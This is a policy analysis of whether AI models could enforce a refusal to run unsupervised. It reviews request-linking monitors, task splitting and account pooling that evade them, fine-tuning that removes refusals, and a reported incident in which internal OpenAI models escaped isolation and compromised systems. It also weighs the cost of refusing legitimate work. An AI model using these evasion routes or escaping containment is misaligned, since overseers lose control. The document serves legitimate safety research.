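*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) starts from an expert's list of the components an attack needs, such as a fake login page and an email to carry the link. The system records which components each session produced, combines the records for each user, and raises an alarm once a user has collected enough components, even if each session looked harmless. Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios to compare it with a monitor that judged each session alone.

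*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares requests across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a second model reads its requests together. Few requests reach that stage, so the delay is negligible for about 99 per cent of traffic. The researchers tested the monitor on simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones.

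Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi built about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work for *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), some containing split tasks. Each split task stays within one conversation, so the monitor receives the pieces already grouped.

| Test | What the monitor combines | Pieces judged separately | Pieces judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, using Llama 3 70B | One user's queries | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.86 |
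| Isak and Dressman | One user's sessions | 45% of attacks caught, 96% of alarms correct | 75% caught, about 95% of alarms correct |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 10 times as much harmless traffic | Similar requests from all accounts | 75% caught, 2.7% of harmless conversations refused | 81–87% caught, 2.4–3.1% refused |
| The same monitor, 100 times as much | Similar requests from all accounts | 55% caught, 1.5% refused | 66% caught, 1.5% refused |
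| Pramod and colleagues | Messages in one conversation | 78% caught, at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged | 93–96% caught, at most 10% flagged |

Judging the pieces of a task together helped in every test, but the false alarms would be a burden at scale. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 15,000 of them.

Many of the alarms also came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each first alarm fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. On split tasks, their best monitor's first alarm fell in that window only half the time, and most of the others came too early. An autonomy limit would also need good timing, because it has to stop the agent at a particular action and not several steps before.

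Attackers can also adapt. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that an attacker who mixed in many harmless queries could make their monitor raise more false alarms. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months and used the results to improve it. They conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence.

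A larger problem for autonomy refusal is that all four monitors look for harm. The kettle question and the other 39 requests would all get low suspicion scores, so the second model would never read them. A monitor for autonomy would need to look for different patterns, such as each reply turning up in the next request, or an account asking a question every three minutes for 30 hours.

A monitor that links separate requests might catch careless customers, though no published test shows how many. It would show that 40 requests form one task, but not whether anyone was supervising it, because a student who pastes each reply into his terminal produces much the same chain of requests as a program does.

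### The privacy cost of linking requests

A provider that links requests must keep and compare records of its customers' work. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of privacy techniques, notes that prompts routinely contain personal details, proprietary code and information about the customer's organisation, and occasionally passwords. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Most of the models they tested as monitors flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request. In real use, some of the flagged conversations would be interrupted or sent to a human reviewer even though no harm had followed.

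A provider monitoring for misuse can limit how much it stores. It could keep only the most suspicious queries, or follow Isak and Dressman and keep a row of yes-or-no entries for each session instead of the conversation. A provider monitoring for autonomy can't choose what to keep by how suspicious it looks, because an autonomous run may be harmless throughout, so it would have to link requests from everyone's ordinary work.

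The provider could store only each request's time, account and a hash of its text. These records would reveal much less about the content, but an employer or a court that obtained them could still learn when each person worked and how quickly they approved an agent's actions.

### Work spread over accounts and providers

Isak and Dressman assume the attacker uses a single account. They suggest future systems could link requests across accounts by payment details, device or internet address, which are harder to create in large numbers than user names. These details would also identify people more precisely, so using them would further reduce privacy.

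Some people already spread their requests over many accounts to use models cheaply or for free. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes public software projects that pool accounts and rotate requests among them. It also cites a case in which attackers created thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or routed paid traffic through them. The same software would get around a limit that counts actions by account, though none of this was meant to hide autonomous use.

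Brown, Bhargav and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping requests by content instead of by owner. Their method works only if the pieces of an attack resemble each other, and its advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. It would be even weaker against autonomous use, since similar harmless questions from 40 accounts usually come from 40 people with the same question.

If a customer sent half of a task's requests to one provider and half to another, neither provider could see the whole task. Providers could pool their records, but that would mean sharing their customers' private work with competitors. The pooled records would still miss any step the customer ran on its own copy of a model.

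### Whether splitting makes agents worse or dearer

Supporters of autonomy refusal can reply that splitting a task makes agents perform worse. People give agents whole tasks because a model works better when it knows the goal and what has already happened. If the drop in performance were large, many customers would rather supervise an agent than split its tasks.

Some evidence supports this reply. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that splitting a question lowered a model's accuracy when the model was willing to answer the question directly. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) also warns that smaller subtasks are not always better and recommends testing how far to divide each kind of task.

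In other tests, splitting a task avoided enough refusals to outweigh the loss of context. Isak and Dressman gave nine models the pieces of two harmful tasks in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7 per cent when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26 per cent when they arrived as successive messages, and 37.4 per cent when each piece went to a fresh session. In separate sessions, refusals caused a smaller share of the failures and lost context caused a larger share. Splitting made little difference for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

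*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that worked better when split into single moves than when done in one session. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time, in a version that takes over a million moves. Leading models usually fail much smaller versions when they attempt the whole puzzle at once. Each call to a model included only the information needed for one move, and the system collected answers from several calls until one answer led by a fixed number of votes.

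If each call is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and all wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*v*).

If each call is right 99 per cent of the time, making one call per move would probably produce an error within the first few hundred moves. Repeating the call until one answer leads by four votes takes about four calls per move and leaves roughly a 1 per cent chance of any error in a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models were good enough.

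The puzzle is unusually easy to split into separate requests because its rules never change, the researchers defined the steps in advance, and a short description contains everything needed to choose the next move. Much routine office work is probably more like this puzzle than like designing a new program, where an early choice can affect a decision hundreds of steps later.

In open-ended work, something has to choose each next request. If another AI model does this, that model is the autonomous agent, and the customer can choose one that doesn't refuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, direct instances of the stronger GPT-5.2 on hard cybersecurity exercises. Each instance saw one narrow subtask. The open-weight model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37 to 40 per cent with this help.

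Splitting a task can even save money. Suppose each of 40 steps adds 1,000 tokens to the record. A basic scaffold that resends the whole record at each step sends 820,000 tokens in total, while 40 separate requests of 2,000 tokens each total 80,000. Discounts for repeated text narrow the difference, and voting or a separate planner would add to the cost of splitting.

A business would also compare what it would lose by splitting the work with what it would spend on supervision. If an agent that works in pieces makes a few more mistakes but saves a night shift's wages, the business may choose to split the work. No published test appears to have given a current flagship model the same long, ordinary job with and without its context, so nobody knows how large the loss would be. Better models may need less context for each step, which would reduce the loss, but they may also become so much more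 productive in long sessions that the loss grows.

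## Fine-tuning, open weights and developers' unrestricted copies

Splitting a task gets around a refusal without changing the model, but anyone who holds the weights can also change the model and no longer needs the provider's servers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters. Most of the limits described so far are also external. When someone runs a downloaded model, the provider has no account to suspend and no requests to link, and no outside server checks a signature before releasing a tool call. The only remaining limits are in the weights, either a trained refusal or an ability that the model lacks.

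Fine-tuning can easily remove a trained refusal. Several research groups showed this in 2023 with models such as Llama 2, and one found that even fine-tuning on harmless data could unintentionally weaken refusals. One explanation from that year, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model already has, so a little more training can remove the wrapper. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that dozens of steps (weight updates) of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best safeguards that developers add after the main training.

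Without retraining, a downloaded model would still refuse to operate autonomously, and many users lack the skill to retrain it. But one skilled person can publish an altered copy for everyone else to use.

### Safeguards built to survive retraining

*Tamper resistance* is the degree to which a safeguard survives such changes. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build it in with a method called TAR. In each round of training, TAR simulates attackers who fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, then adjusts the model to reduce

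λ₁ × (safety loss after the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The threat model is an attacker with full access to the weights and a free choice of data and settings, but a limited budget, typically 500 steps.

The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways. The table gives average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about three dangerous subjects, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

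| Subject | No safeguard | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the dangerous knowledge inaccessible but reduced general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It did much less to protect refusals, and that result matters more for autonomy refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5 per cent with Llama's ordinary refusal training.

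In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) later put TAR and another method, RepNoise, through harsher tests, and they caution in the abstract against over-reliance on such methods in their current state. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Few Steps Further* that changes as small as a different random seed or prompt format could overturn the original conclusions.

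In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied, and every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. One defence, TAR, lowered its model's highest score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, against 0.45 without TAR, although some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

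Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker trains for longer. They applied six defences to four models, attacked each at three settings, and continued for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.372 on a similar scale. For Llama-3.1 at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. The main exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model, though that model was also less capable from the start. Each run used one random seed and the same dataset, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the figure for any single defence.

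Their explanation is that the developer has to commit to a defence before release, while the attacker chooses a training budget afterwards. Every defence they surveyed assumes an attacker with a limited training budget, such as the 64 steps that TAR simulates, and an attacker who keeps training eventually exceeds that limit.

Some defences allow harmful fine-tuning to succeed but make it ruin the model's general abilities. This would work badly for autonomy refusal, because fine-tuning on ordinary agent tasks can also wear refusals away. A model that broke down under such training would also break down when an honest company fine-tuned it for supervised work.

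### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, such as "pathogen". Their stronger filter removed all of these documents, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A weaker version used a classifier to check some of them and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

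The researchers considered an attacker who fine-tunes the finished model on scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. The researchers admit that this is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200.

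The defence also failed when the information came from outside the model. Filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, circuit breakers, prevented this, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. They tested only small models without chat training, on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to a modern agent.

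Work from 2026 suggests that filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, they report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, roughly meaning that a filtered model would need thousands of times as much training to catch up. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in models that work with protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins reduced performance on viral tasks, especially in larger models. The paper ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

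### Why filtering would not work for autonomy

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but fails for propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Other groups trained models without toxic text and found that some became easier to jailbreak. Refusing to work unsupervised is a propensity, so filtering probably could not create it. A developer would have to filter out the ability to work autonomously instead.

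The ability to operate autonomously consists largely of planning, using tools, noticing errors and keeping track of a goal. The text that teaches these skills has no distinctive vocabulary. Recipes, repair manuals, laboratory protocols and discussions of broken software all show how to reach a goal in steps, and filtering them out would remove much of what makes a model useful. A programmer who reads and approves every command needs the model to plan just as well as one who leaves it running unattended.

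An attacker could also restore the ability to operate autonomously more easily than knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good data to be the main obstacle to restoring dangerous knowledge, since the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. But ordinary business already produces data on agents at work, because every supervised coding session leaves a record of plans, tool calls and results. A company can fine-tune a model on its own records without doing anything suspicious.

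Rathi and Radford's result is the strongest evidence against this argument, because medicine is a broad field and they still removed it with only a modest loss of other capabilities. But planning is probably harder to filter out, because it appears in text about every subject, while a classifier can recognise text about medicine.

A developer could target narrower knowledge, such as how to copy a model to new servers or disable monitoring software. That might reduce the risk of losing control of an agent, but it would not stop a shop from using an agent to revise its prices overnight with nobody watching.

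Newer research tries to block the relearning itself. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether training on clean data from a separate source can give a forbidden ability to a released model that otherwise works normally. An autonomy limit would need similar protection. However, if the forbidden ability were planning, a successful seal would also prevent honest customers from training the model to plan better under supervision.

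### A model that is poor only at long tasks

A developer might try to remove only a model's ability to complete long tasks and keep its short-range planning. Most models already have this weakness to some degree, because errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.7 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. It would complete 86 per cent of tasks with 50 steps and 5 per cent of tasks with 1,000 steps.

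A customer could fix this in the scaffold. The scaffold would use the voting method described earlier for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, repeating each step until one answer led by two votes. This would take slightly more than two calls per step and raise the success rate on 1,000-step tasks from 5 to about 99 per cent. As with the puzzle, this works only if the scaffold can query the model about each step separately.

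The developer could instead train the model to become unreliable once a session passes a certain length. A scaffold could get around this by starting a new session with a short summary of the work so far. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model on long tasks, as researchers already do to stop agents from giving up early. No published experiment appears to have made a model poor only at long tasks and then measured how much training restores the ability, so restoring it could take anywhere from hours to months.

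Even a durable weakness of this kind would block some supervised work and allow some unsupervised work. It would stop a programmer who carefully supervises an agent all afternoon, because her work may need hundreds of tool calls, but not the sales agent that sent 400 unread emails in four minutes, which might need only one. The weakness would still help against the most worrying case, an opaque system that carries out a long plan of its own, as long as nobody built a scaffold to compensate.

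### How far open models are behind

If developers can't build a lasting limit into open-weight models, a rule for closed models matters only until open models can do the same work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

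Other measures give different gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, from October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) estimates 3.4 months for one pair of models, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's four months to nearly eight. The post also warns that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because companies hosting open models do not always run them well.

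These estimates suggest that a closed-model rule would delay unattended use of AI at any given level of ability by between three and eight months. After that, customers could download an open model of similar ability and leave it running overnight. The rule would continue to have an effect, because the newest closed models would always be some months ahead, but it would hold back only the abilities that open models had not yet matched. Researchers could need far longer than this delay to understand how models work.

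A lag of a few months could still provide the adaptation buffer mentioned earlier, particularly in cybersecurity, where the lag is longer. The rule would also give some customers a reason to switch to open models sooner, even if those models were slightly worse. That could bring open-model developers more revenue and shorten the lag.

Governments could extend the rule to companies that host open models. Running the largest ones takes expensive hardware, so many customers rent access, and their requests pass through the hosting company's servers. The host could check signatures and limit sessions much as a closed-model provider would. These checks would not apply to customers who run models on their own hardware, and nobody can recall weights already downloaded.

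### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the new version on its own servers. The provider therefore still controls how the model is served and can intervene at several points where an open-weight developer can't. Hossain and colleagues distinguish defences that work during fine-tuning, for example by mixing in safety examples, from those that repair a model afterwards. Both kinds require control over the training.

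The provider can also limit how much training the customer does. Hossain and colleagues tried a weak attack of at most 64 training steps, using data that was only 2 per cent harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against it, the harmfulness of one attacked model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, though on another it fell only to 0.41. Booster was largely ineffective against the full attack. Defences that fail to protect open weights may therefore still be worth using in a fine-tuning service.

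Screening the customer's data is less reliable. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which harmful training data passed a provider's checks. In their own tests, even harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards, although much less than deliberate attacks did, so honest customers can also cause damage.

Fine-tuning data that weakens a model's refusal to operate autonomously would contain almost nothing suspicious for a provider to screen out. A company that wants a better purchasing agent would upload records of completed purchases, many with no person in the transcript because the manager approved the orders in another program. These records would teach the model to finish without asking. A provider could reject every such example, but then it could hardly sell fine-tuning for agents.

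Retesting the model after fine-tuning would work better. The provider could run each new version through the same matched sessions it used to train the refusal. But at 300 test sessions per version, as in the earlier example, 1,000 customers' models would need 300,000 sessions, repeated after every update. Enforcing the limit on the server would take less work, and a customer's fine-tuning can't change it there.

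### The developer's own copies

Developers always have versions of their models without the finished safeguards. A copy exists from before the refusal training, and safety testing creates more. The Singapore Consensus says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, so a careful developer has to make such a version itself. Developers also run many agents unattended during training and evaluation, and a model that refused to operate autonomously would interrupt this work.

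The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 came from models of this kind. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models "operating under reduced safeguards". The main one was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

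OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and detecting an attack is easier than stopping it in time. Still, the finding suggests that the public versions had protection that the more dangerous internal setup lacked.

A trained autonomy refusal would probably not have helped, because OpenAI would have had to switch it off to run the evaluation. Under the working definition given earlier, the refusal would also have allowed most of the run and stopped the agents only when they tried to access something outside the test environment. A gate on outgoing connections could have enforced that limit, but the models had already defeated controls with much the same purpose.

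CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company's plan includes stronger confinement, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and changes to training. This fits the earlier argument for combining outside rules with a model that accepts being stopped.

An autonomy rule that exempted internal research would exempt some of the most capable models, but one that fully covered research would block many of the tests that show whether a model is safe. A compromise would let developers run unrestricted copies unattended inside sealed environments and require a person to approve anything that leaves them. This depends on how well the environments are sealed and on staff responding when containment starts to fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging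 Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to assess the models' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The behaviour that led to the breach had emerged more than two months earlier.

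## What refusing legitimate automation would cost

The fifth premise is that society can bear the cost of a limit on autonomous use. That cost has three parts:

- **Forbidden automation:** harmless unattended work that the rule stops on purpose, such as an agent that sorts customers' complaints overnight.
- **Mistaken stops:** supervised work that the rule interrupts because the model or the server wrongly concludes that nobody is watching.
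- **Approval time:** the time people spend reading and answering requests so that their agents can continue.

If a provider asks for proof of presence more often, it will stop fewer supervised sessions by mistake, but its customers will spend more time proving they are there.

### How much work a strict rule would stop

In Anthropic's sample of almost a million API tool calls, described earlier, at most 73 per cent had a human in the loop. A rule that stopped every call without one would therefore have stopped at least 27 per cent of them in early 2026.

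The 27 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Counting hidden reviewers would lower it, and applying a stricter standard for "in the loop" than Anthropic's would raise it. A rule that required someone able to reject the next action could stop far more than 27 per cent.

The estimate also counts calls, which are a poor measure of useful work because stopping an overnight run at its third call loses the whole run. The sample covers one provider's customers, and usage has changed since. A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. It leaves out non-interactive use, which the company calls "a substantial share of activity".

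A strict rule would affect complex work most. By the same subtraction, it would have stopped at least 33 per cent of calls on highly complex tasks and at least 13 per cent on the simplest ones.

### Who leaves agents unattended

The earlier working definition is milder than the strict rule because it lets an unattended agent read freely and make some reversible changes. The table applies that definition to groups of tool calls from Anthropic's study and lists each group's average scores out of 10.

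| Agent's work | Autonomy | Risk | Result if nobody is supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 | Continues, because it only reads |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 | Stops before the first trade |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 | Stops before the first reminder |
| Watching email for urgent business messages | 7.5 | 1.7 | Continues if the alerts go only to the user |
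| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 | Stops before contacting anyone except the user |
| Putting fixes on live websites | 4.8 | 3.6 | Continues for up to *k* fixes, if someone can reverse them |

Some of these results are hard to defend. A meeting reminder is nearly harmless, but the rule would stop an agent from sending one because it can't be unsent. In a fire, waiting for approval could be the most dangerous option. Agents that sort customer-service requests also scored above 6 for autonomy. Some of the actions in the table may be simulations, so it shows kinds of use, not how many real businesses depend on them.

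Programmers who build agents to run without step-by-step prompting often leave out human approval. Macedo found an approval step in 36 per cent of the fifty agent loops in the public catalogue discussed earlier. The steps were concentrated around actions that were destructive, cost money, changed a live system or reached outsiders, which is roughly where the working definition would require them. A schedule or an event started 22 per cent of the loops, and a person started the rest, though that person may not have stayed for the whole run. Macedo coded the catalogue by hand and warns that it is not a random sample.

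Neither study counts people who use agents because of a disability. Someone who can't easily use a mouse or read a screen might have an agent fill in forms or book travel, and each approval would bring back some of the effort the agent had removed. This person may well be present throughout, so the rule's main drawbacks for them would be the time spent on approvals and the agent stopping by mistake.

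### The time that approvals take

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, and a person needs 30 seconds to read, think about and approve each one, rather than the five seconds assumed earlier for a quick signature.

| Approval required for | Number of approvals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 200 | 100 minutes |
| One call in five | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Irreversible actions only (0.8 per cent) | About 2 | About 1 minute |

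The middle row represents a rule that covers all consequential actions. Its share is invented, and the true share would depend heavily on the kind of work. Thirty seconds is also too long for a one-line command and too short for a long script. The table leaves out waiting, which can take longer than reading. If the manager is at lunch, an agent that needs one minute of her time may sit idle for an hour.

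Anthropic found that each prompt in Claude Code led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. If each approval took 30 seconds, approving 10 actions would take five minutes, whereas the median turn in the company's earlier measurements lasted about 45 seconds. People who know their subject well would spend more time on approvals, because Claude took about 12 actions per prompt in experts' sessions and five in novices'. That would mean six minutes of approvals per prompt for an expert and two and a half for a novice.

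Approving every action would also involve people in choices they now delegate. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

### Which gains depend on nobody watching

Forbidding automation sacrifices little if supervised agents can do nearly the same work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched people who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier, and measured how much more the adopters produced 21 to 30 weeks later.

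They distinguish autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, from two kinds of agent. "Sync" agents (supervised, in the table) work while the developer monitors them. "Async" agents (unsupervised) take a task and work alone until they finish. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a published version.

| Output | Gain from autocomplete | Gain from supervised agents | Gain from unsupervised agents | Unsupervised agents' share of the total gain |
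|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 19% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 48% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated | Unknown |

The last column divides the gain from unsupervised agents by the sum of all three gains. It suggests that developers limited to supervised tools would have kept most of the extra commits but lost about half of the extra pull requests. The unsupervised agents could not publish releases themselves, so the roughly 30 per cent gain in releases comes from the other tools, though some of the agents' code presumably ended up in releases.

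A well-designed rule might allow even the extra pull requests, because a person still has to review an unsupervised agent's proposal before it becomes part of the project. Under the working definition, the agent could prepare the proposal in a restorable workspace and then stop.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurred. Claude Code can work either way, and a programmer can leave a "supervised" agent running while she does something else. Some of the gain attributed to supervised agents may therefore depend on letting them work unwatched. The data on agents come from 2025, and the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November, so current agents probably have a larger effect.

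The cumulative gain was 180 per cent for commits and only 30 per cent for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as review. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra output can replace human effort. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Even if *A* grew without limit, the factor could not exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent.

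The model is highly simplified and was fitted only to the autocomplete data. If it is roughly right, forbidding unattended work would reduce finished software by less than the coding figures suggest. But the time people spend on approvals would be a bigger loss than it looks, because it uses human effort that is already scarce.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more benefit, either. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. These figures also leave out software that companies build for internal use.

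### Faster work and thinner review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

The raw increase was 2.09 times. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers' main estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending.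 In code collections created before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

The company achieved this partly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. To restore 89 per cent coverage at the new volume, people would have had to review 31 per cent more pull requests (0.89/0.68 ≈ 1.31), and each reviewer was already handling about twice as many as before.

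The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, so lighter review did no obvious immediate harm, though it could have let through defects that take longer to appear. The study does not separate attended from unattended agents, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain if agents refused to run unattended.

Human review is also limited in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. For "fleet operators", whose coding runs largely unattended, the rate was below 30 per cent, down from about 50 per cent before agentic tools were in use. Since this group already had a low review rate, unattended agents explain only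 part of the gap between it and others. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

If a rule required real review, people would spend more time reviewing than they do now, because many would have to start reviewing work they currently let through.

### Mistaken stops

No deployed model has been built to refuse autonomous operation, so the evidence on mistaken refusals comes from safeguards against harmful content. In 2026, some of the clearest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Their work includes finding weaknesses and testing whether an attack would succeed, so their requests resemble an attacker's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

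OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* concedes that the company's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". The admission is credible because it goes against the company's interest, although OpenAI made it while announcing a programme that removes the safeguards for approved customers. Neither the complaints nor the admission establishes how often a defender's agent stops by mistake. Jones and colleagues' experiment is a more controlled example, in which the model that refused most often also refused all the harmless practice pages.

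Mistaken stops also affect less powerful models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* argues that OpenAI made work harder for developers of high-volume services by adding strict safeguards even to GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheaper model. OpenAI says its approach to GPT-5.6 is to start conservatively and improve with experience. If a provider introduced autonomy refusal the same way, customers would probably face the most mistaken stops early on, when they were deciding whether to stay.

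Suppose a rule wrongly stopped 5 per cent of supervised sessions, and each stop delayed work by ten minutes. The average delay would be 30 seconds per session, less than two approvals take. But most people would lose nothing, while a defender whose agent stopped during an attack could lose far more than ten minutes.

### Friction or the purpose of the rule

Anthropic argues that a requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic's internal data offer some support. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and figures like these could easily miss a rare disaster.

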